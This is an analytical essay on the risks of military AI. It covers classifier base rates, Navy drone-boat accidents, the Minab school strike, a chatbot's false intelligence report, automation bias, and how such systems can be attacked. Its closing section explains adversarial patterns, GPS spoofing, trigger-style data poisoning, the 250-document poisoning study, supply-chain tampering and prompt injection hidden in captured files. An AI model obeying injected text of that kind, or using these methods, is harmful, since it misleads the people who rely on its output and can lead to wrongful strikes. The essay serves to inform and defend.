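About two out of three flagged vehicles are harmless, although the classifier is right about 98% of all the vehicles. The reason is that there are 99 harmless vehicles for each hostile one, so a small error rate among them adds up to more than all the real finds. Statisticians call the hostile share the base rate. If it changes, so does the meaning of an alarm from the same classifier:

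| Hostile vehicles among 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 200 | about 5% |

An army might test a classifier on equal numbers of hostile and harmless vehicles, find that 98% of its alarms are correct, and then use it over a town where so few vehicles are hostile that most alarms are wrong. A detection rate alone, such as the 70% that Ukraine's defence ministry reports for its platform, doesn't show what share of alarms are false.

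If a higher cut-off lowered the detection rate to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 0.2%, the drone would correctly flag 80 vehicles and wrongly flag about 20. Four out of five alarms would be correct, but the drone would miss 20 hostile vehicles instead of 5.

If a second, equally accurate check made mistakes independently of the first, requiring both to agree would cut false alarms from 198 to about 4 and still find about 90 hostile vehicles. Running the same model on the next video frame isn't an independent check, because a tractor that looks like a tank in one frame will probably look like one in the next. A different kind of sensor, or a person on the ground who knows the tractor's owner, is more useful.

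A false alarm can kill people only if a person or a machine acts on it. If an autonomous weapon attacked every flagged vehicle and each carried two people, the 198 false alarms would endanger 396 people, even though the classifier was working as specified. If a person has to approve each strike, the number endangered depends on how many of the 198 mistakes that person catches.

### Drone boats off California

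Recent accidents in US Navy tests reportedly involved problems with commands, safety locks and communication between programs, which any AI weapon also depends on. Nobody died, and none of the public accounts lists a model mislabelling an object as a cause.

**A software fault stopped a group of Navy drone boats in May 2025.** The Navy was trying to launch 30 boats when some rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen idled. They became a hazard to other vessels, and crews were still towing them ashore at 9 a.m. the next day. The boats used Lattice, autonomy software made by the defence company Anduril. Four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss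 of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports that Anduril acknowledged a software fault had forced crews to tow several boats to shore, apparently in the same incident. The company said engineers had fixed the fault before testing resumed.

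Stopping is often a sensible response to a fault because a stationary boat can't chase anyone, but a boat that stops in a shipping lane or under fire is a danger.

**A drone boat capsized a support boat on 23 June.** The support boat was towing the drone out of a California harbour when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and flipped it, throwing the captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reported that the Navy blamed an "inadvertent command" but didn't say whether a person or a technical fault had sent it.

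The journalist Katrina Manson gives a fuller account, reposted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on the boat's autonomous mode. In that mode, the boat had to stay 80 metres away from all other objects, but it was still tied to the support boat and dragged it along as it drove away. The captain could not take control. Manson adds that the drone later turned back towards the capsized boat, for reasons that remain unclear, and another captain blocked it with his vessel.

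The operator sent the wrong message, but the design let a single message remove the safeguard while people were nearby. In response, the Navy's program added a clear display of the boat's mode and a physical button that blocks accidental commands.

**Software trouble preceded a collision between two drone boats in July, but the full cause is not public.** One boat stalled during a test, and another ran into it while officials tried to fix a software glitch. Video shows the moving boat hitting a wave and riding over the front of the stationary one (The Maritime Executive, *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision off California*, 2025). One anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error together caused both this collision and the June accident. The software failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems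 and the separate autonomy software. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. After the collision, the Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which had supplied autonomy software for some of the boats.

The Navy has since armed one of these boat types, the GARC. In July 2026 it drove a GARC carrying an explosive warhead into a decommissioned ship during an exercise (*U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time*, The Maritime Executive, 2026). Reuters had identified a GARC in the video of the 2025 collision. The earlier accidents show why a lock that one mistaken message can open would be unacceptable on a boat with a warhead, though they don't show that the armed boat was unsafe, since it may have used different software or a remote driver. An unclassified GAO report released in June 2026 called on the Navy to improve how it develops autonomous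 systems (Ceder, *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*, 2026).

### Are people any better?

People misidentify targets too. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Defenders of military AI therefore argue that software only needs to make fewer deadly mistakes than the people it replaces. This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfect software, but whether a given system meets the lower standard has to be measured.

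A fair trial would give people and software the same scenes, sensors and time to decide. It would include snow, smoke, damaged vehicles and objects missing from the training data, with the same share of hostile targets as the place where the army planned to use the system. Researchers would count missed enemies as well as false alarms, since a crew that never fires makes no false alarms. They would also count the people each mistake could kill, because mistaking a bus for a tank is much worse than confusing two types of tank.

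The number of decisions also matters. An analyst who checks 200 vehicles a day might find 90% of the hostile ones and wrongly flag 3% of the rest. The classifier from the earlier example is better on both measures, but it checks 10,000 vehicles a day. If 1% of vehicles are hostile, the analyst raises about 6 false alarms a day and the classifier raises 198. The classifier also finds 95 hostile vehicles while the analyst finds about 2, so it raises fewer false alarms for each one found. An army may reasonably prefer the classifier if it checks every alarm carefully. If it strikes on every alarm, using the classifier would endanger about 33 times as many harmless vehicles each day as using the analyst.

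It can also be hard to say whether a person or a machine made the mistake. In a third friendly-fire incident in 2003, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the fighter bombed the Patriot's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Defense Science Board says those responsible for the attack believed it was an enemy battery. The Patriot's error had led to theirs, so counting the incident only as pilot error would make the Patriot look safer than it was.

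The most useful trial would compare soldiers who have the software with soldiers who don't, because an army has to decide whether to use it. Such a comparison also needs records from combat. In 1991 the Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders chose not to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and their recordings revealed the clock error.

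## Why human approval does not always catch the error

When a person has to approve each strike, a false target leads to deaths only if that person misses the mistake. They may miss it because the evidence is on a different computer, because they have no time to look for it, or because they assume the software has already checked. American officials describe all three problems in the events that led to the bombing of a school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026.

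### The school at Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school on the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account of how this happened is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times also published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It relies on officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who spoke anonymously and could share only some of what they knew.

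Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* gives a death toll of 168, but also a later count by the local prosecutor of 156, including 120 students. Bloomberg's numbers are close to the prosecutor's. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, a journalist who follows Iranian media said in March that nobody had independently confirmed the Iranian figures.

The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. By 2017, the school had its own entrances and was walled off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school operated openly, but nobody updated the American databases that listed the site as a Guard facility.

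An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, which planners use for targeting. Anyone who looked up the site in that database would have found it listed as a Guard facility.

Targeting staff also had satellite pictures, but they were about seven years old and didn't show the school, according to a New York Times finding relayed in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, because pictures taken seven years before the strike would date from early 2019 and should show the playground. The pictures may have been older, or too coarse to show paint on the ground.

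In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials said this order left less time to finalise the target list. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave high priority to the Guard's naval division. The Minab site, which still had its old label, became a recommended target for the first day.

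The target then went through the same kind of review as others. Such reviews have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If each of the six groups had an even chance of noticing a wrong target, independently of the others, only one wrong target in 64 would get past them all. But their judgments aren't independent if they all start from the same database entry. A lawyer may correctly conclude that it is lawful to attack a Guard naval facility, and a targeting officer may correctly choose the missile to destroy it, but both will have approved an attack on a school if the building listed as the facility is a school.

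### What Maven did and what staff expected

The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data into one picture for commanders. Staff use it to coordinate operations, from targeting to command and control. In the process that led to the Minab strike, they used it after the first intelligence inputs and before the later reviews. Staff had entered the school, with its old classification, along with other possible targets. Preparing such a list, including checking how each target served the operation's aims, used to take hours. With Maven, staff did much of this in several minutes.

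The officials told Bloomberg that some people at Centcom relied too much on Maven's AI, expecting it to flag outdated information or contradictions in the intelligence behind a target. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir denied that its software was to blame and said there was no evidence that it was. The company also said it isn't responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting weaknesses in the intelligence. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

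Palantir's denial and the officials' account can both be true. Nobody has shown that Maven misread an image or changed a label, and the wrong classification was years old. The software could have worked as specified while its users relied on a check it didn't perform. In that case, they may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was sound, although it wasn't evidence about the school either way.

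After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. The staff's expectation therefore looks less foolish, since software can evidently do some of this checking. But the new functions might not have saved the school, because Maven would have needed access to the system that held the analyst's note to find it. A simpler check, such as a warning that nobody had confirmed a site's use for seven years, might have been enough.

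The same kind of mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had picked the wrong building while trying to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its former address. An intelligence officer's doubts about the target didn't stop the strike.

AI does change how many targets an army can prepare in a day. The expected number of wrong strikes is:

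wrong strikes = targets × share with a false record × share of false records that reviewers miss

Suppose an army attacks 100 targets a day, 1% of the records are false, and reviewers miss one false record in five. It will make one wrong strike every five days. If software raises the number of targets to 1,000 a day and hurried reviewers miss half of the false records, the army will make five wrong strikes a day, which is 25 times as many from only ten times the targets. These figures are invented, but they show how faster software can lead to more mistaken deaths without making any errors of its own.

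### From ten reviewers to one

The Pentagon used to have more people whose job was to look for civilians near a target. The Biden administration expanded this work after a misidentification led to a drone strike that killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of the units. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in total. Centcom's team went from 10 people to one.

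No member of the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. Such reviews were never mandatory but had become routine. The team would normally have mapped the civilian surroundings, estimated who was there and looked for less risky ways to strike. The officials couldn't tell whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

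There is some reason to think a human check would have caught the error, because a person who asks which civilians use a building has to look beyond a military database, and this school wasn't hidden. But the full team might not have reached Minab in time. At half an hour per site, checking 1,000 sites would take one person working ten hours a day 50 days, and ten people five days. Even ten reviewers would have had to start early, or begin with the sites most likely to have civilians nearby.

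Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, that members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings in July. The full report was still unpublished in September, although the officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon said the strike remained under investigation. Al-Ahed News' *Pentagon Report on Deadly Minab School Strike Delayed* relays a Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections in November. Al-Ahed is a Hezbollah outlet, so its description of the senior officials' motives deserves caution.

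In September, UN investigators reached a harsher conclusion than the officials had. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and wrote that the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". On the officials' account, the people who approved the strike believed they were attacking a Guard facility, so Minab counts as a mass-casualty failure. It is also the clearest known case of such a failure in which AI-enabled software was part of the process. Without the report, it is impossible to judge how much the AI contributed compared with the old record, the schedule and the staff cuts.

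### The cargo of a Chinese ship

In the same war, a person did catch an AI error, though only shortly before an operation was due to begin. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a story for CNN, described an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Other outlets' accounts of the CNN story give this sequence:

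1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, produced intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about it.
3. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for nuclear weapons.
4. The analyst used AI a second time to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
5. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off.
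6. Officials looked at the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's part in it and called off the operation.

The accounts disagree about the second step. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed the chatbot a mix of classified intercepts and public information. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that the chatbot combined them. If the analyst chose the material, he at least knew what the answer was based on, but if the chatbot found some of it, he may never have seen the passage that caused the error.

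Chatbots make such errors because the AI behind them, called a language model, writes by repeatedly calculating which words are likely to come next. Developers train the model on huge amounts of text and then on examples of helpful answers. This training makes its sentences plausible but doesn't guarantee that they are true. People in the field call a confident false answer a hallucination. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, give the example of a model that cites an article that doesn't exist and attributes it to a real author.

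This kind of mistake is easy to make with cargo lists. Suppose a manifest lists vacuum pumps and strong aluminium tubes, which have ordinary factory uses but can also go into machines that enrich uranium. If an analyst asks whether the goods could belong to a nuclear program, "yes" is accurate but provides almost no evidence that the ship is supplying one. A careless summary could then change "could belong" to "belong". Nobody has published the analyst's question or the chatbot's answer, so it is unknown whether this happened.

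The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Officers learn to trust the format of an intelligence report because it normally means an analyst has weighed the sources. A chatbot can copy the format without weighing any sources. An officer reading the finished document could not tell from its style that the central claim came from a machine.

The story looks better supported than it is, because the many articles about it repeat CNN's reporting and don't confirm it. Four unnamed people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, but only two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and only two said that aircraft were in the air. One called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product, and neither the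 Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii responded to its questions. Central Command didn't immediately answer a request for comment either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

"Almost started a war" is also one person's opinion. In 1993 American officials wrongly accused a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none, and the result was a diplomatic quarrel. An armed boarding during a war is more dangerous than a search in port, but one wouldn't necessarily have led to fighting between the US and China.

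We don't know what made officials look again. US forces may always check the sources before boarding a foreign ship, in which case the safeguard worked, though rather late. Or one officer may have happened to ask a good question, and the military was lucky. Either way, senior people had a reason to study the ship because it was a single, politically sensitive operation, whereas the Minab site was one of more than 1,000 sites.

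### More reports, checked by fewer rules

One CNN source said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. More could occur as AI use expands. In January 2026 Hegseth published a strategy to give the department's three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models. But Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that, according to officials who spoke to CNN, different parts of the government use different tools and there is no single standard for verifying their output.

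With that many users, even rare errors happen often. If each of the three million asked one question a day, and one answer in a million was both false and alarming enough to set off an operation, there would be three such answers a day. The real rate is unknown, and most staff don't ask about ships' cargo. Still, a tool can seem reliable to each user while regularly producing false alarms for the people who have to act on them.

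Intelligence officials told CNN that AI puts pressure on analysts to produce reports faster. Several sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*. This claim rests on the impressions of colleagues, who may be older.

### When the screen was right

People can also misread correct data from a system, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did before shooting down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military jets also used, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship's Aegis system, the US Navy's most advanced for tracking aircraft, correctly showed the airliner climbing along a normal civilian route. But crew members called out that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking jet might. The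 captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

Navy investigators later read the ship's data tapes, which showed that the aircraft had been climbing the whole time. They concluded that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had interpreted what they saw to fit that expectation. One operator had also reported a military identification code, although Aegis had recorded only a civilian one from the airliner. He had probably picked up the signal of a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

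The display made the mistake easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude, so to find out whether an aircraft was rising or falling, somebody had to read a number on a small display, wait and compare it with the next one. That is much harder during a gun battle than in an office.

At Minab, staff trusted a check that didn't exist. Aboard the Vincennes, the crew would have saved 290 people by trusting the numbers on their displays. A rule to distrust machines would not have helped. Reviewers need to know when to trust the machine, which is harder than being suspicious of it in general.

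### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, ignoring a machine that is reliable. A reviewer who overcomes one may fall into the other.

In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues tested automation bias with students who monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that alerted them to events and recommended actions. It was usually right, but it missed some events and gave some bad advice. Students without the aid noticed 97% of the events that it missed, while students with the aid noticed only 59%, because they had come to wait for its alerts. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and they knew the gauges were accurate.

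The first result resembles Minab, where staff seem to have treated the absence of a warning as information. The second resembles the Chinese ship, where an analyst passed on a false answer. But students in a laboratory risk nothing by being wrong, so an officer has far more reason to check.

Horowitz and Kahn studied a military task with many more people, surveying 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser was supposed to be, and measured how much people relied on the advice.

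People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the AI's advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to beginners' overconfidence, since people with a little experience have learned what a tool can do but not where it fails. People's answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be.

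If that pattern holds in armed forces, giving AI to three million people at once is risky because many of them would move from no experience to a little, the level at which Horowitz and Kahn found the most automation bias. A short introductory course might leave an analyst worse at checking the AI's output than before.

But soldiers may not behave like the public. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed ordinary adults partly because they saw no reason for military staff to do an identification task differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested this by comparing people at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public. The military group had more accurate views of AI and was less prone to automation bias. The paper presents this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and argues that training in decision-making and AI can reduce the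 risk further.

This is encouraging, but participants in an experiment haven't been awake for 20 hours with hundreds of targets still to approve. Training also can't help a reviewer who never receives the evidence. An unbiased officer who saw only the Guard label and old pictures of Minab might still have approved the strike. *What is Human in Judgment?* notes that automation bias is only one of the risks of decision-support software, and that some failures come from decisions high up in an organisation rather than from the operator. The deadline and the staff cuts before Minab were decisions of that kind.

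### What would make approval a real check

A reviewer needs enough time to discover that a target is wrong. In air defence there may not be enough. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the British Tornado. But a school building doesn't move, and the US had held a file on the Minab site for years. Commanders would object that surprise matters, because Iran could have fired back while the Americans were still checking. That is a fair objection to delaying the whole attack, but a weaker one to leaving a few doubtful buildings until the second day.

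Time to review helps little without independent evidence. Six people who read the same entry provide roughly one check. A second analyst should read the manifest and decide what the cargo is before reading a chatbot's summary, so that the summary doesn't influence his judgment. For buildings, a military could let classifications expire, so that a site nobody has confirmed for, say, two years goes back to "unknown" and can't become a target until somebody finds a recent picture of it. This would have exposed the problem at Minab, but it would also require a lot of dull work on sites that had not changed.

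A military can also measure whether its reviewers catch errors, as airport security services do by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans. Suppose planners secretly add 20 wrong targets to a list of 1,000 in an exercise, and reviewers catch 5 of them along with 10 real mistakes. If real mistakes are as hard to spot as the planted ones, the reviewers caught about a quarter of them, so the list held about 40 and about 30 remain. Without such a test, a commander who sees reviewers approve every target can't tell whether the list has no errors or the reviewers are missing them.

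Finally, a reviewer must be able to refuse a target. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab could only leave a note. If a reviewer has to prove that a building is a school before anyone removes it from the list, most doubtful targets will stay on, because proof takes longer than the schedule allows. Letting a reasonable doubt suspend the target would require the person who wants the strike to find the evidence. Reviewers would then sometimes protect real military sites, and soldiers might die as a result. A commander could keep the right to overrule them, provided he does so by name and in writing.

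## How military AI can be hacked

The people who approved the strike at Minab relied on a record that was wrong by accident, but an attacker can falsify such a record deliberately. Attackers can also mislead a weapon's sensors, tamper with the data its model learned from, insert malicious code into an update or take over a radio link. Most known attacks on weapons have only stopped them or sent them off course. To kill dozens of people, an attacker also has to get an armed weapon to a place with many people before anyone stops it.

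### Misleading the sensors

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise. The noise must be stronger than the real signal when it reaches the weapon's receiver. This is easy against satellite navigation, because signal strength falls with the square of distance and GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up. A jammer 10 kilometres from a drone is 2,000 times closer than the satellite, so its signal would arrive 4 million times stronger at equal power, and still four times as strong with a millionth of the satellite's power.

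Jamming deprives a weapon of an input without changing its software, so it usually just disables the weapon. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, reports that fairly basic jamming easily defeated autonomous drones that US start-ups had sent to Ukraine. A jammed drone can still kill someone when it falls, but the attacker doesn't choose who it hits.

Spoofing replaces the real signal with a false one. A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the time signals take to arrive, and a timing error of one millionth of a second changes a measured distance by 300 metres. The attacker therefore needs a transmitter that imitates the satellites with slightly wrong timing. Imitating encrypted military signals is much harder than imitating the civilian ones that many cheap drones use.

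Suppose false signals make a missile's computer place it 500 metres east of its true position. If the computer otherwise steers correctly, the missile will land 500 metres west of its target. Spoofing saves lives if the missile lands in a field, but if it hits a block of flats, people die there instead of at the target, possibly without the defender knowing.

In 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone and claimed to have guided it down with false satellite signals, a technique called spoofing. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the public evidence doesn't show which account is right. Ukraine reportedly uses spoofing to divert Russian attack drones, and some have crossed into Belarus. In both cases the aim was to capture the aircraft or get rid of it, not to send it to a new target.

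An adversarial input is an image, signal or text made to cause a model to err. Adversarial images work because an image model adds up the effects of thousands of pixels. Suppose, as a simplification, that an image has 10,000 pixels and an attacker changes each one so slightly that the score for "bus" moves by 0.001. If every change raises the score, the total increase is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. In the earlier example, where a classifier scored "tank" at 6 and "bus" at 1, this would raise "bus" to 11, and the classifier would label the tank a bus. Random noise of the same size would raise the score at some pixels and lower it at others, typically moving the total by only about 0.1. A model that copes well with dust and grain can therefore still fail when an attacker designs the pattern.

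An enemy on a battlefield can't edit the pixels in a drone's camera, so he has to paint a pattern on an object or attach one to it. The pattern has to work from different distances and angles, in rain and under mud. Researchers manipulated models through their inputs as early as 2014, according to *SABER*, in which the Pentagon research agency DARPA outlines a program to test attacks on battlefield AI. But they have usually tested such attacks in simulations or in much more controlled conditions than a war. DARPA adds that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, and that the risk to AI on the battlefield therefore remains largely unknown.

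A second sensor makes the attacker's job harder or easier depending on how the software combines the two sensors' reports. Suppose a pattern on a bus makes a camera report a tank half the time and, independently, makes a thermal sensor do so one time in ten. If the weapon requires both sensors to agree, the pattern works 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of the time. If either sensor's report is enough, it works 1 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 55% of the time. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the ground vehicles in DARPA's tests carry colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, while the drone carries colour and thermal cameras, so the testers have to consider effects on several sensors.

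The easiest use of an adversarial pattern is for an army to paint it on its own tanks so that the enemy's model misses them. To get a bus full of civilians attacked, someone would have to reach the bus, or copy its appearance in a way that confuses the model, and would have to want the enemy to commit an atrocity. Some armed groups might want that, since the enemy would take the blame.

### Tampering with the training data

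Data poisoning means putting false examples into the data a model learns from. A crude version makes the model worse at everything, which developers will probably notice in testing. A hidden trigger is harder to find. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of tanks that have a yellow triangle on the turret, all labelled "truck". The model can easily fit these pictures by linking yellow triangles with trucks, and no other picture contradicts the link because no other vehicle has a triangle. The model still labels ordinary tanks correctly and passes its tests, but it labels any tank with a triangle as a truck.

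The attacker needs access to the training data. Anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of adding to the data of a language model trained on text from the internet. Military drone footage is less exposed, so an attacker would need an insider, a dishonest labelling contractor or access to the network that stores it.

Researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many false examples, or poisoned documents, it takes to compromise a language model. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that 250 poisoned documents compromised the models to a similar degree at every size, even though the largest models had learned from more than 20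 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, 250 poisoned documents would be one in 24,000 in the smallest collection and about one in a million in the largest. An attacker who needed the same share of the largest collection as of the smallest would have had to plant about 10,800 documents. A plausible explanation for the constant number is that the model learns nothing about the trigger from clean documents, so adding more of them doesn't undo what it learned from the poisoned ones.

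The experiment is only indirect evidence about weapons. In the main test, the trigger made the model write gibberish. An officer would notice if a targeting program did that, so the army would lose the use of the program rather than strike the wrong building. Making a model give a plausible false answer about a chosen target is a different task, and 250 documents might not be enough for it. The researchers also put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past any filtering by the developer. Their models produced text, were smaller than the largest commercial ones and were unrelated to weapons.

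Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform offers developers 5 million labelled frames. If 250 false frames were enough to plant a trigger in an image model, an attacker would have to corrupt one frame in 20,000, but nobody has shown that the number applies to image models. The same pattern also held for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job, and this finding may be more relevant. An army that buys a commercial model and fine-tunes it on its own data can't assume that the size of the original training data protects it.

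Some models keep learning after an army puts them into service, so an enemy can feed them false examples by behaving unusually. In Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the researcher Ayeza Areej warns that an adversary could use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to create weaknesses in how such a system adapts. For example, an army could drive its supply trucks in the pattern of a civilian bus service for a month, until the model stops flagging them. The model might then also mistake real buses for trucks. Areej notes that most AI systems don't keep learning in this way, and that the 2026 drone attacks she cites didn't involve systems that do.

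### Suppliers and updates

Going through a supplier is an attractive way to hack a weapon because the weapon's owner willingly installs the supplier's software. The attacker needs access to a company that writes part of the code, trains the model or makes a chip, and his changes have to get past the company's checks. The altered software then arrives through the normal channel with a valid digital signature. In principle, it can do anything the real software can, including disabling the weapon, changing its targets or handing control to the attacker.

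The best-known example from ordinary computing is the SolarWinds attack of 2020. Hackers, whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence, hid code in an update to network management software, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The hackers exploited only a small fraction of those customers and used their access to spy. Hackers who have spent months getting into a government network usually gain more by reading its email than by breaking something and revealing themselves.

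Supply-chain tampering has also killed people. In September 2024, thousands of pagers and radios belonging to members of Hezbollah exploded in Lebanon, killing more than 30 people and wounding thousands. Israeli intelligence had arranged for the group to buy devices with explosives inside. The operation shows that a state can tamper with equipment its enemy buys. It doesn't show that a hacker could turn an army's own weapons against people, because the attacker supplied the explosives as well as the trigger.

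The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare* reports that the Pentagon increasingly depends on private software not designed for military use. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in April 2026 that the government's contracts don't suit software that changes continuously and needs regular security updates. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over the company's refusal to loosen its limits on surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, not over tampering.

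Slow updates are also dangerous. The Intercept (2018) reported that GAO auditors had found a weapons program that took months to install security patches due within three weeks, because each patch required so much testing. During those months, anyone who learned of the flaw could try to exploit it. But an army that installs updates within hours has less time to notice a malicious one. It must test updates enough to catch bad ones without leaving known flaws unpatched for months.

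### Radio links and control stations

Attackers can do the most damage with a weapon if they can send it valid commands. They may then be able to steer it, change its target or fire it, so this is the most likely way for them to take full control of it.

Intercepting a communications link is much easier than controlling it. In 2009 American forces found that militants in Iraq had used cheap commercial software to record unencrypted video from Predator drones. There was no evidence that the militants could fly the drones.

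A well-designed link authenticates commands. The control station combines each message with a secret key to produce a code and sends both. The weapon repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and ignores the message if the codes differ. Even a short code of 32 bits has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an attacker is very unlikely to guess it if the weapon allows only a few attempts. An attacker will therefore look for a weapon without authentication, steal the key or break into the control station, where the software adds a correct code to any command entered.

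An attacker may begin by physically entering the station and hack its systems afterwards. The Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) sent teams to try to enter secure facilities in nine missions during the 2025 fiscal year. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the teams found weaknesses at multiple sites that then gave them a way into computer networks. The office also ran events on how an adversary could exploit military and civilian data links and transponders, the devices that identify an aircraft by radio, but the public report doesn't give the results. The Patriot shootdowns showed that a missing identification signal can help make a friendly aircraft a target.

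Removing a weapon's radio link takes away one way to hack it. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, and Areej reports that investigators found an Nvidia chip and cameras in it but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator. Nobody could have hijacked such a drone by radio or called it back. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considers the argument for autonomy strongest when a weapon has no communications, but also considers a fatal error most likely in that case.

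### Text that a language model processes

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. An attacker can exploit this by hiding an instruction in a document, a technique called prompt injection. For example, an analyst might ask a model to summarise 500 captured files, one of which contains an instruction to describe a certain warehouse as a missile store. The model may follow that instruction instead of reporting that the file contains it. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, and there is no bug in the code that an engineer could simply fix.

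The attacker only needs to get text to the model. He could post it on a website that analysts monitor, leave it on a phone he expects the enemy to capture, or send it in a message he expects the enemy to intercept. He doesn't need access to a military network, because the military itself loads the text onto it.

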